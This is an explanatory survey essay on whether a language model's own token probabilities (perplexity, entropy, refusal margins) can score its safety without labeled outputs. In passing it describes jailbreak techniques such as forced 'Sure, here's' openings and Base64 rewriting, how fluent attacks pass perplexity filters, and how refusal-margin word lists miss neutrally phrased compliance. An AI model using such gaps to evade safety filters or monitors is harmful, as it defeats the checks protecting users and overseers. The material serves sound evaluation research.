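# Can a model's own likelihoods measure its safety without labeled harmful outputs?

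## What would a safety score built from a model's own probabilities measure?

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots write by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Anyone who can read the probabilities can also use them to measure how likely a model is to write a given sentence, without waiting for the model to write it.

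Safety evaluation, which tests models for harmful behavior, has mostly relied on the text models write rather than their probabilities. Evaluators send a model a set of prompts, collect the answers, and have people or a second model mark each one as harmful or safe. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, includes toxicity, bias, ethics, truthfulness and robustness. The central case here is narrower. A user asks for help with something dangerous, such as building a bomb, and the model either helps or declines. Marking the answers takes time and money, so researchers have proposed label-free scores, computed from the model's probabilities without a person or machine marking its outputs. Whether such a score measures safety depends on what information the probabilities contain.

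### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text the model computes one raw number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The logarithm of this probability is the token's log-probability. The probability of a whole answer x after a prompt c is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

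log p(x | c) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the likelihood of the answer. It shrinks as the answer grows, so a long text has a tiny likelihood even when every word in it is predictable. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the n tokens before undoing the logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · log p(x | c) )

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, while a perplexity of 10 means its predictions were, on average, as good as an even guess among ten tokens. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) credits the measure to Jelinek and colleagues in 1977. Perplexity is attractive because computing it requires no ground truth, but the guide warns that a model can be confident in a completely nonsensical answer.

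Perplexity also depends heavily on a model's training data, so *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) rules out comparing it directly between different models or datasets. If a dangerous recipe had a perplexity of 9 under one model and 12 under another, the first model might simply predict all recipes better, without being more dangerous.

Entropy describes the whole spread of next-token probabilities, where perplexity concerns only the tokens that actually occur in a text:

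entropy = −Σᵢ p(token i) · log p(token i)

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of about 1.39. If one of the four has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy drops to about 0.17. Calculating the entropy of whole answers would require summing over every possible text, so researchers estimate it from samples. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up statements, includes a detector that averages the negative log-likelihood of several sampled answers and treats a high value as a warning. For safety, neither high nor low entropy is naturally a warning, because a model that puts 97% of its probability on "Sorry" can have exactly the same entropy as one that puts 97% on "Sure".

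In teacher-forced scoring, evaluators supply a finished text and read off the probability the model gives to each of its tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in models that grade other models, gave the model a question with its answer and computed perplexity over only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. For safety testing, the supplied text might be a harmful answer that the model would almost never produce by itself.

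A teacher-forced score is the same on every run, while generated text changes with the random seed and sampling settings. For this reason, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, prefer likelihood-based scoring by default wherever it is available. But for toxicity and adversarial-prompt tests, they have a second model grade generated text. They use likelihoods mostly for knowledge and reasoning questions with fixed answer options. Those questions already have an answer key, but for a safety test someone has to work out which answers are bad.

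### How safety testers keep score

A base model has learned only to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers turn it into an aligned model by training it further to follow instructions and to answer harmful requests with a refusal. A jailbreak is a change to a harmful prompt, or to the model's settings, that gets the model to comply anyway. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of appending "Begin your answer with 'Sure, here's'" and of rewriting the request in Base64 encoding.

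The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial or harmful prompts that draw an output judged harmful. The judge is often a language model or classifier that takes the prompt and the answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. According to Raza and colleagues, a toxicity classifier reports the softmax probability of its "harmful" class, and a language model acting as judge can report an average over its rating tokens, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities come from a judge that its developers trained or instructed to recognize harm, not from the model being tested.

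Researchers commonly use AUROC to check whether a score separates harmful cases from safe ones. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random harmful case above a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *When No Benchmark Exists*, although their score comes from a judge model. They ran an intact model ten times and a copy without its refusal behavior ten times, which makes 100 possible pairs with one run from each. For one model size, the AUROC was 0.98, equivalent to ranking 98 of those pairs correctly. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a score can have a perfect AUROC without showing where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

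### Harm probability

For a single prompt c, the quantity that a safety evaluator would most like to know is the total probability of all the harmful answers the model could give:

harm probability of c = Σₓ p(x | c) · h(x, c)

The sum runs over every possible answer x, and h(x, c) equals 1 if x is a harmful answer to c and 0 otherwise. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity as the chance that an answer sampled from the model is harmful. Small values matter in a service with many users. By the paper's arithmetic, a harm probability of one in a million produces about one harmful answer a day if the service receives a million queries daily.

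The model supplies p but not h, because its logits give a number for each token and none of those numbers marks a text as harmful. An evaluator could show the tested model its own answer, ask whether the answer is harmful, and read the probability of "yes". The tested model would then be a judge model, and the score would depend on what it had learned about harm in training.

Harm probabilities depend heavily on h. For example, Angell and colleagues use a judge that returns one of five values from 0 to 1, and they count an answer as harmful at 0.75 or above. If they had set the cutoff at 0.5, every harm probability would have stayed the same or gone up, without any change in the model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge that evaluators use from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer violates a company's policy. Evaluators want conclusions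 about the criterion but normally have only the judge. A definition can also be precise without being sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

The likelihood of a single text can differ greatly from the harm probability. For example, if a model gives each token of a 50-token harmful answer a probability of 0.8, the answer's perplexity is 1/0.8, or 1.25, close to the minimum of 1. The probability of the whole answer is 0.8^50, or about 1.4 in 100,000. An evaluator who sampled a thousand answers would have about a 1.4% chance of seeing it.

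Neither figure is the harm probability, because the same instructions can be written in many ways, for example with a synonym or a reordered step. If 1,000 rewordings each had the likelihood of the original, together they would make up about 1.4% of the model's answers, and 10,000 would make up about 14%. The harm probability depends on where the remaining 20% of probability goes at each token. It could be close to 1 if that 20% goes to other ways of giving the same instructions, or as low as 1.4 in 100,000 if it goes to tokens that turn the answer into a refusal. The perplexity of the original answer is 1.25 in both cases. The likelihood of one harmful answer is therefore only a lower bound on the harm probability, and often a very low one.

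Averaging over tokens can mislead in another way. Suppose the first token of a supplied harmful answer has a probability of 0.001, since the model nearly always opens with a refusal, and the other 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.95. The perplexity is then about 1.21, slightly lower than in the first example. But all answers that begin with that token, harmful or not, have a combined probability of only 0.001. Whether the model complies or refuses may depend on very few tokens, and averaging over fifty largely hides their effect. This is one reason some researchers look only at the opening of the answer.

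### Where judgment enters a label-free score

A safety score can depend on earlier decisions about what counts as harm even if nobody labels the tested model's outputs. Someone first has to choose the prompts by deciding which requests a safe model should decline, and a list heavy on weapons will give different results from one heavy on fraud or self-harm. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the prompts in a test as a sample from a wider population of harmful goals, which studies often leave vague. Most jailbreaking studies also equate safety with refusing such prompts, an assumption that Chouldechova and colleagues note is increasingly disputed. A high refusal score would not show, for example, whether the model also refuses a nurse who asks about overdoses.

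Teacher-forced scores also need reference answers. An evaluator needs a harmful answer to compute its likelihood, and whoever wrote or selected that answer has already labeled it. The score still qualifies as label-free because the label applies to an outside text, not to the tested model's output. The score also depends on how the answer is worded. A model may give a low probability to one version of a dangerous recipe because the style is unlike its own, and a much higher probability to a version in its own style.

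Scores that detect refusals need a list of refusal words. Chouldechova and colleagues describe simple phrase matching as one kind of judge, and probability scores can work similarly by comparing the probabilities of tokens such as "Sorry" and "Sure". This method can count an answer that opens with "Sure, I understand why you ask, but I can't help" as compliance, and an answer that apologizes and then gives the instructions as a refusal. A list made for English also must be remade for every other language.

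Calling a model safe based on its perplexity or margin requires a threshold, and setting one is largely a policy choice. For example, the default settings in the framework by Raza and colleagues give the top mark to a model that refuses between 85% and 95% of unsafe prompts and at most 5% of safe ones, so a model that refuses every unsafe prompt would miss the top mark. An organization could reasonably choose other limits, but it cannot derive them from the model.

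The scores that researchers have proposed differ in how many of these choices they need.

| Score | What the evaluator reads from the model | What people have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of a harmful answer | Log-probabilities of a supplied text | Prompts, reference answers, cutoff |
| Entropy | Spread of the next-token probabilities | Prompts, and whether confidence counts as good or bad |
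| Refusal margin | Score of the top refusing token minus score of the top agreeing token, at the start of the answer | Prompts, two word lists, cutoff |
| Log-probability margin | Average log-probability of a set of bad answers minus that of matched good answers | Both sets of answers, and how to match them |
| Likelihood shift | Change in the log-probability of the same text after further training (fine-tuning) | The text, and how large a change matters |
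| Steadiness | Change in a score after a small change to the prompt or the model | The changes to try, and how much movement to tolerate |

A harm probability also depends on the system's settings. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax, so a low value concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high value spreads it out. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator puts before the user's text, also changes the probabilities. A score computed at one temperature with no system prompt may therefore not describe the product that people use.

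Finally, researchers still need labels to check whether a score works. They have to compare it with judged outputs at least once, on some set of models and prompts. After that they may use it without labels, hoping the relationship holds in new cases.

Some scores built on log-probabilities are not label-free, even in the narrow sense. Expected calibration error measures whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time, so calculating it requires the correct answers. Raza and colleagues distinguish it from perplexity on this basis.

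### Why evaluators want such scores

The most obvious reason to use a model's own probabilities is that it takes less work than sampling and judging answers. In one experiment, Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful prompts, or 3.13 million answers for every model tested. That is too many for people to read, and a judge model has to process each one. Teacher-forced scoring of one reference answer per prompt would take 313 passes through the model.

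Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that reviewing outputs about bioweapons, hate speech or intimate images shared without consent is psychologically taxing, and that too few people have the expertise to review some of them reliably. Likelihood scores could limit this exposure to one small set of reference answers, which someone would still have to prepare but evaluators could reuse for many models.

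Many languages and sectors have no labeled safety test. Gautam and colleagues describe existing safety benchmarks as expensive to build and often made for English first, and they give the example of a Norwegian public agency choosing between models. A score that needs only a model and some text would appeal to such an agency, but the agency would still need harmful prompts and refusal phrases in Norwegian.

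In a few domains, generating test outputs is a crime. Suriyakumar and colleagues studied audits of image models for child sexual abuse material, which auditors in the United States and several other jurisdictions may not lawfully try to generate, even for a test. Their method uses the model's internal activations instead of its likelihoods, and it still learns from labeled examples of modified models. In the UK, ministers can now permit selected organizations to possess image generators for such material for purposes such as testing, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

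### Access to the probabilities

All of these scores require the tested model's token probabilities, or the weights from which to compute them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can read every logit at every position. With a hosted model, the provider decides which probabilities users can see. Raza and colleagues distinguish services that return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens at each position from services that return none. A short list of likely tokens is enough to compare the options in a multiple-choice question, but generally not enough to compute perplexity. This is a particular problem for safety work, because an aligned model often gives very little probability to the opening tokens of a harmful answer, so they may not make the list. Teacher-forced scoring also needs log-probabilities for text that the evaluator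 supplies, and a service may return them only for text that the model has generated.

Log-probabilities have become harder to get from the leading commercial models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove all requests for them unless the model's reasoning is turned off, which is possible with the smaller GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, but it ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the matching response field empty, according to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that they still worked with Gemini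 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that this is intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them.

Reasoning models would be difficult to score even with full access. Such a model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, so the probability of the answer given the prompt is a sum over all the chains of thought that could come before it. The token probabilities of the visible answer give its likelihood after only one of those chains. To estimate the likelihood given the prompt alone, an evaluator has to sample many chains and average the results, which requires part of the computation that likelihood scoring was supposed to avoid.

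Outside researchers can compute the full range of these scores only on open-weight models. For most of the leading commercial systems, only the developers can compute all of them.

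## Does perplexity tell harmful text from harmless text?

Researchers have used perplexity to look for harm in two ways, and it has been a poor guide in both, although it can pick out gibberish. Some researchers score models by comparing the perplexity a model assigns to harmful and harmless sentences, on the theory that a safe model should assign higher perplexity to harmful text. Others score users' prompts and flag those with unusually high perplexity, because some attacks on chatbots contain strings that ordinary users would never type.

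### Scoring harmful and harmless sentences

*An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023) turned the theory into a single number called a safety score. The study used 6,541 English sentences about 13 groups, including Muslims, women and people with disabilities. The sentences came from ToxiGen, a dataset generated with GPT-3, and most of the harmful ones are insinuations rather than open insults. Three annotators rated each sentence from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very harmful), and ratings of 4 and 5 counted as harmful.

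The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the perplexity of each sentence under the model.
2. Divide it by the sentence's toxicity rating, which gives a scaled perplexity.
3. Pair every harmful sentence with every benign one. A pair earns one point if the harmful sentence has the higher scaled perplexity, half a point for a tie, and otherwise nothing.
4. Divide the points by the number of pairs.

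With n harmful sentences of perplexity X, m benign sentences of perplexity Y, and ratings t, the score is

S = (1/nm) · Σᵢ Σⱼ F(Xᵢ/tᵢ, Yⱼ/tⱼ)

where F stands for the points in step 3. A score of 1 means that every harmful sentence is less likely than every benign one after scaling. Without the division in step 2, S would simply be the AUROC of perplexity.

Hosseini and colleagues tested 24 models, including GPT-2 and several versions of BERT. BERT is a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, so it has no ordinary perplexity and needs an approximation. All 312 scores, one for each model and group, were below 0.5, ranging from 0.17 for a BERT model on Native Americans to just under 0.50 for DistilRoBERTa on Asians. Taken at face value, these scores mean that every model assigned higher likelihood to the harmful sentences than to the benign ones.

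Before scaling, harmful sentences had a higher average log-perplexity than benign ones in all seven model families. For GPT-2, the averages were 3.67 and 3.45, or perplexities of about 39 and 32. Dividing by the ratings reverses the order. A harmful sentence with a perplexity of 39 and a rating of 4 drops to about 10, while a benign sentence with a perplexity of 32 and a rating of 1 stays at 32. A model that gave every sentence the same perplexity would score 0 instead of 0.5, because harmful sentences always have the larger divisor. The low scores therefore seem to come largely from the human ratings, not from the models' probabilities.

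Comparisons between models are less affected, since the ratings are the same for all of them. But Hosseini and colleagues found that their score agreed little with other measures in these comparisons too. Among models that generate text from left to right, the score for women had a correlation of only 0.11 with Regard, a classifier that judges how favorably text portrays a group. The researchers suggest that their score detects implied hate that existing classifiers overlook. But the correlation would also be weak if the score were only slightly related to what the models write.

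*SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022) allows a more direct comparison between perplexity and the text a model writes. It contains 367 everyday scenarios, each with safe advice and physically dangerous advice, the latter taken from satirical Reddit forums. For a kitchen that smells of burned popcorn, the safe advice is to open the windows, and the dangerous advice is to microwave a can of air freshener. GPT-2 gave the safe advice a lower perplexity in only 44% of scenarios, so a perplexity test would suggest that the model favors dangerous advice. Yet when GPT-2 wrote three continuations for each scenario, human raters judged only 1.5% of them physically unsafe.

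Both results can be true, because comparing two supplied sentences doesn't measure the total probability of all dangerous advice. Levy and colleagues add that the exact wording may matter and that GPT-2's training data, which included pages linked from Reddit, may have contained similar jokes. The 1.5% also makes GPT-2 look somewhat safer than it is, because many of its continuations gave no advice that anyone could follow.

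SafeText also tested COMET-GPT2, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on commonsense knowledge. The model gave the safe advice a lower perplexity than the unsafe advice in 45% to 56% of scenarios, depending on the wording that linked scenario and advice. By this measure COMET-GPT2 looked slightly safer than GPT-2, but raters judged 7% of its continuations unsafe, more than four times GPT-2's share.

Researchers can also use perplexity to read a model's answer to a question about harm. In *ChineseSafe*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) drew test samples from 205,034 Chinese texts, about half of them unsafe, and had models classify them as safe or unsafe. They evaluated 26 systems by their written answers. For the 22 open models, they also computed the perplexity of each possible label and took the label with the lower perplexity as the answer.

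The two methods rank the 22 models quite differently. The rank correlation between the published accuracies is about 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order.

| Model | Accuracy from written answers (rank) | Accuracy from perplexity (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat | 76.8% (1) | 68.1% (2) |
| Mistral-7B | 70.4% (5) | 43.0% (20) |
| Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-70B | 65.3% (9) | 40.4% (22) |
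| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 62.9% (11) | 70.4% (1) |

Perplexity was less accurate for 15 of the 22 models, and several scored below the 50% expected from guessing. With this method, GLM-4-9B-Chat labeled more than 99% of all texts unsafe, and OPT-13B labeled fewer than 3% unsafe. For such models, the method may mostly measure which label is more predictable regardless of the text.

ChineseSafe also needs labels, and it tests whether a model recognizes unsafe text, not whether it writes any. *StereoTales* (2026) makes the same distinction for bias. It reports that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a question-answering test of bias, but notes that models that do this well may still express biases in open-ended writing. It therefore examines text written by 23 models in 10 languages. The three perplexity experiments used old models, and none tested whether a current chatbot's perplexities predict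 its behavior.

### Stereotype scores and bias in use

Researchers have tested this idea longest on stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two datasets from 2020, contain pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotyped sentence, so 50% means no overall preference. The score requires no labeled model output, but crowd workers wrote the pairs and decided which sentence was the stereotype.

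The datasets' original scoring methods differ in how they handle common words. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, write them as follows for masked models, where M is the set of words that change between the two sentences and U the set of words they share:

StereoSet = (1/|M|) · Σ log p(w | U), summed over the changed words w

CrowS-Pairs = Σ log p(w | the other words in U, M), summed over the shared words w

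StereoSet's formula can score a word higher just because it is common. For example, "John" may be more probable than "Mary" in a sentence about a doctorate because "John" occurs more often in the training data. CrowS-Pairs avoids this by scoring only the words that both sentences share.

If these scores measure bias in use, models with higher scores should behave in more biased ways. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, looked for this link across hundreds of models and found none that held reliably. Their internal measure used word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, so the result is only indirect evidence about likelihoods. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) did include CrowS-Pairs. Across five models, CrowS-Pairs scores correlated less than some embedding-based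 scores with gender bias in guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with more uneven StereoSet scores across groups also wrote more uneven text. They had models continue sentences from Wikipedia about different groups and used a classifier to detect stereotypes in the results. The correlations were −0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion. None was statistically significant, even though the classifier's training data included StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

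Only 12 of the 19 models in the study were suitable for generating text. With 12 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link. Cao and colleagues also tried to match the two measures better. Using the same racial groups in both raised the correlation for race from −0.18 to 0.08, and drawing the writing prompts from StereoSet raised it to 0.02, but both values are too close to zero to be useful.

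Kaneko and colleagues tested 28 masked models, made up of seven originals and three versions of each that had been treated with different methods to reduce bias. They measured gender bias in three tasks: guessing occupations, rating the similarity of sentences, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Before the models were trained further on these tasks, the rank correlations between their CrowS-Pairs likelihood scores and their bias on each task were −0.17, −0.08 and 0.16, none of them significant. StereoSet had one significant correlation, 0.53 with the sentence-similarity task, which fell to 0.38 after the models were trained on it. The treatments generally lowered the likelihood scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have counted the treatments as successes, but bias often rose in the other two tasks, guessing occupations and judging whether one sentence follows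 from another.

Mismatched measurements may explain part of this record. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) criticizes earlier studies, including the one by Cao and colleagues, for using likelihoods on one side of the comparison and a classifier on the other, and it proposes matched measures instead. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) says that probability-based measures are still informative, but that researchers generally consider measures of generated text the most reliable. A literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a bias score can change while a model's behavior stays the same. Hosseini and colleagues also report that the creators of the CrowS-Pairs dataset no longer recommend using it.

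The scores remain in use, partly because they work on models that cannot yet answer questions. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked both scores across more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. In the open model OLMo 2 1B, bias scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, and then changed little, even during post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to address bias during pretraining.

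That conclusion depends on the scores capturing bias that matters in use. Early checkpoints often could not give valid answers to BBQ, so the account of how bias develops relies on likelihoods. Post-training may instead change how a model answers users without much changing the likelihood of a standalone sentence about Italians. Developers do most of their safety training during post-training, so a score that hardly changes during that stage would be a poor test of whether the training worked.

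Scores for individual types of bias can also be noisy. Across ten copies of one small model that differed only in their random seeds, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by about 4 percentage points, but the score for physical-appearance bias varied by more than 19.

### Perplexity tracks how often similar text occurred in training

Yahia and colleagues also found that a model preferred a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the training data. They controlled for sentence length and the frequency of individual words, so common names alone don't explain the result. Language models learn to predict their training data, so they assign higher likelihoods to frequent combinations of words.

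In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) directly measured how perplexity relates to the familiarity of phrasing, using an open model whose training data is public. They took simple true and false statements and produced altered versions by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them. They counted how often six-token sequences from each version appeared in the training data. These counts had a correlation of −0.69 with average perplexity, meaning that more familiar phrasing tended to have lower perplexity. The correlation is based on only 12 versions of one dataset, so the exact figure is uncertain.

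Typos raise perplexity without changing a statement's meaning. Haller and colleagues found that negation, which reverses the meaning, left average perplexity unchanged. This is a serious problem for a measure of harm. For example, "Don't give a newborn honey" is safe advice, but removing "Don't" makes it dangerous because honey can cause botulism in infants.

Perplexity depends partly on how familiar the wording is, so a model can look dangerous because it predicts a slur that news reports and court documents often quote. The same model can look safe when tested on obscure dangerous instructions because similar wording was rare in its training data. Comparing matched pairs of sentences removes part of the problem, but only if both sentences are equally familiar, which is hard to arrange.

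When a service screens prompts by treating high perplexity as a warning sign, it can flag harmless text that is unusual and miss harmful text that is common. A chemical formula, a badly misspelled question or a message in a little-used dialect may score high, while a plain request for help with a crime may score low because it uses ordinary words in an ordinary order.

### Flagging unusual prompts

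A perplexity filter measures how unpredictable a prompt is and blocks it above some threshold. It doesn't measure what the user wants or how the model would respond. It can still help against attacks that depend on gibberish, which is unpredictable almost by definition.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a filter that makes the role of frequency explicit. It uses no neural network. They counted pairs of neighboring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, and estimated the probability of each token from the one before it:

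p(token b after token a) = count of "a b" / count of "a"

The filter adds one to the count of every pair so that unseen pairs don't have a probability of zero. It computes perplexity over a sliding window of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any window reaches 38,276, a threshold chosen because 99.9% of real text in a separate sample falls below it. At that rate, a service receiving a million ordinary prompts a day would still block about a thousand of them.

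The filter needs little compute to look up counts, its result does not depend on which chatbot it protects, and an operator can see exactly which token pairs caused a rejection. The higher a pair's perplexity, the rarer it was in the counted text. But those counts contain no information about harm. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues note in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (2026) that attacks written in fluent language can pass perplexity filters.

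Their own detector, SENTRY, scores the start of the model's answer instead of the prompt. The model writes ten tokens, and SENTRY computes

score = Σᵢ wᵢ · (−log p(xᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens))

The weights w add up to 1, and a token gets a larger weight if removing it would change the sentence's meaning more. The score is therefore a weighted version of the average used in perplexity, applied to text the model generates. Rubenbauer and colleagues expected jailbreaks to make a model unusually uncertain because they lead to token sequences that were rare in its training data.

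They tested eight open models with 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks. The table shows the average of the middle half of the scores for five of the models.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Plainly harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
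| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Jailbreaks stand out clearly for the Llama models and Mistral, but not for Vicuna, which has little safety training, or Falcon3, which refused all the jailbreaks. A larger test used 200 prompts of each kind to measure how well SENTRY detects successful jailbreaks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of successful jailbreaks it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.81 on Llama 3 8B and 0.35 on Falcon3. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small judge model, scored 0.54 on Llama 3 8B, but it was also given only ten tokens of each answer and normally needs more.

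SENTRY needs no examples of attacks to set its threshold, which is the 75th percentile of the scores for harmless prompts, so it flags a quarter of those prompts. On Llama 3 8B in the smaller test, it caught every successful jailbreak, and 72% of its alarms were correct, but that percentage depends on jailbreaks making up a third of the test. If only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the same threshold would raise about 250 false alarms for every real one. Operators could choose a higher threshold, but they would then miss more attacks. Rubenbauer and colleagues did not test SENTRY against attackers who adapt their prompts to keep the score low.

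Plainly harmful requests score about as low as harmless prompts, or lower. This matters little for the Llama models, because a low score usually reflects a confident refusal. But Mistral complied with 62% of these requests, according to a keyword search that is somewhat unreliable for that model. Nearly three quarters of its responses to them scored below the threshold, so SENTRY would have let many harmful answers through.

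## Is a model's confidence in refusing a sign that it is safe?

A model that is very likely to open with a refusal will usually go on to refuse, so its confidence at the start of an answer is a fair guide to what it will do with that exact prompt. That confidence is a much weaker guide to safety in general, partly because it depends on the words the model uses to refuse. Researchers have mainly measured it with the refusal margin, which compares refusing and agreeing tokens at the first position of the answer, and response entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty over the whole answer.

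### The refusal margin

Aligned models open most of their refusals with one of a few stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this as a shortcut. For each family of models they chose a set R of tokens that typically begin its refusals, added up the probabilities of those tokens at the first position, and took the log-odds:

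P = Σ p(t), summed over the tokens t in R

refusal metric = log( P / (1 − P) )

The metric is positive when the refusing tokens hold more than half of the probability. For Llama and Gemma models, the set of refusing tokens, R, contained only "I", the start of "I cannot". For Qwen models it also contained "As", the start of "As an AI". Later work, such as *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), calls this formula the refusal score, but Arditi and colleagues used that name for a search of the written answer for phrases like "I'm sorry".

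They used the metric as a quick substitute for reading answers when discarding harmful prompts that a model seemed unlikely to refuse and when comparing many edited versions of the same model. For their main results, they generated full answers and checked them with the phrase search and a judge model, because they consider full answers the most accurate test of refusal.

The refusal margin, which Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, call the refusal–affirmation logit gap, uses only two tokens:

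margin = highest logit among refusing tokens − highest logit among agreeing tokens

Both tokens have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

p(top refusing token) / p(top agreeing token) = exp(margin)

A margin of 0 means even odds between the two tokens. A margin of 1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favor of the refusing token, and a margin of 12.7 means about 330,000 to 1.

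Li and Liu computed the margin on 520 harmful prompts for one small model from each of three families, before and after alignment training.

| Model | Median margin, base model | Median margin, aligned model | Odds for the refusing token, aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | 330,000 to 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | 2.7 million to 1 |

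The aligned model had the wider margin on 97.5% to 99.8% of the prompts, depending on the family. When the aligned models always wrote their most probable token, their answers began with a token from the refusal list on 92.1% to 98.8% of prompts. The margin therefore widens with alignment training, as it should, and the first token is a reasonable place to measure refusal on prompts like these.

Li and Liu warn that the margin should be interpreted only within one model, because its size depends on the word lists and on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The Gemma base model, for example, has a wider median margin than the aligned Qwen model, although developers train only the aligned one to refuse. Li and Liu also limit their claims to the first-token margin and do not present it as a measure of a model's overall safety. Small changes to a prompt can close the margin, so a wide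 margin for one wording doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse another.

The large odds also compare only two tokens, rather than refusal with compliance, so they are easy to misread. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.60, "The" 0.39 and "Sure" 0.01. With "I" as the refusing token and "Sure" as the agreeing one, the odds are 60 to 1 and the margin is 4.1, which looks safe. But the refusal metric is only 0.4, close to even odds. If half the answers that begin with "The" are harmful, the probability of harm is about 20%.

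*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined answers to questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse, its most common first tokens were "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). Neither is among the eight agreeing words that Li and Liu use, which include "Sure", "Certainly" and "Absolutely". A margin built from those eight words could therefore stay high while the model became more likely to give a dangerous answer in a neutral, encyclopedic style.

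### Choosing the words

Researchers have chosen quite different words for the same purpose. Like Li and Liu, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight tokens to signal agreement, but the two lists share only "Sure" and "Here", ignoring capitalization. The 2026 list also includes "To" and "First", which begin many step-by-step instructions. The paper's refusal list includes "I", which can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be happy to help."

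The first token "I" can work well as a sign of refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that "I" began the large majority of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers. The same was true of "I" and "As" for Qwen3 8B. But learning this required collecting answers and sorting them into refusals and non-refusals, which is the labeling that the shortcut is supposed to avoid. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* built its lists of refusal tokens for other languages by sending models harmful and harmless prompts in each language and picking the first tokens that were frequent and distinctive in the answers to the harmful ones.

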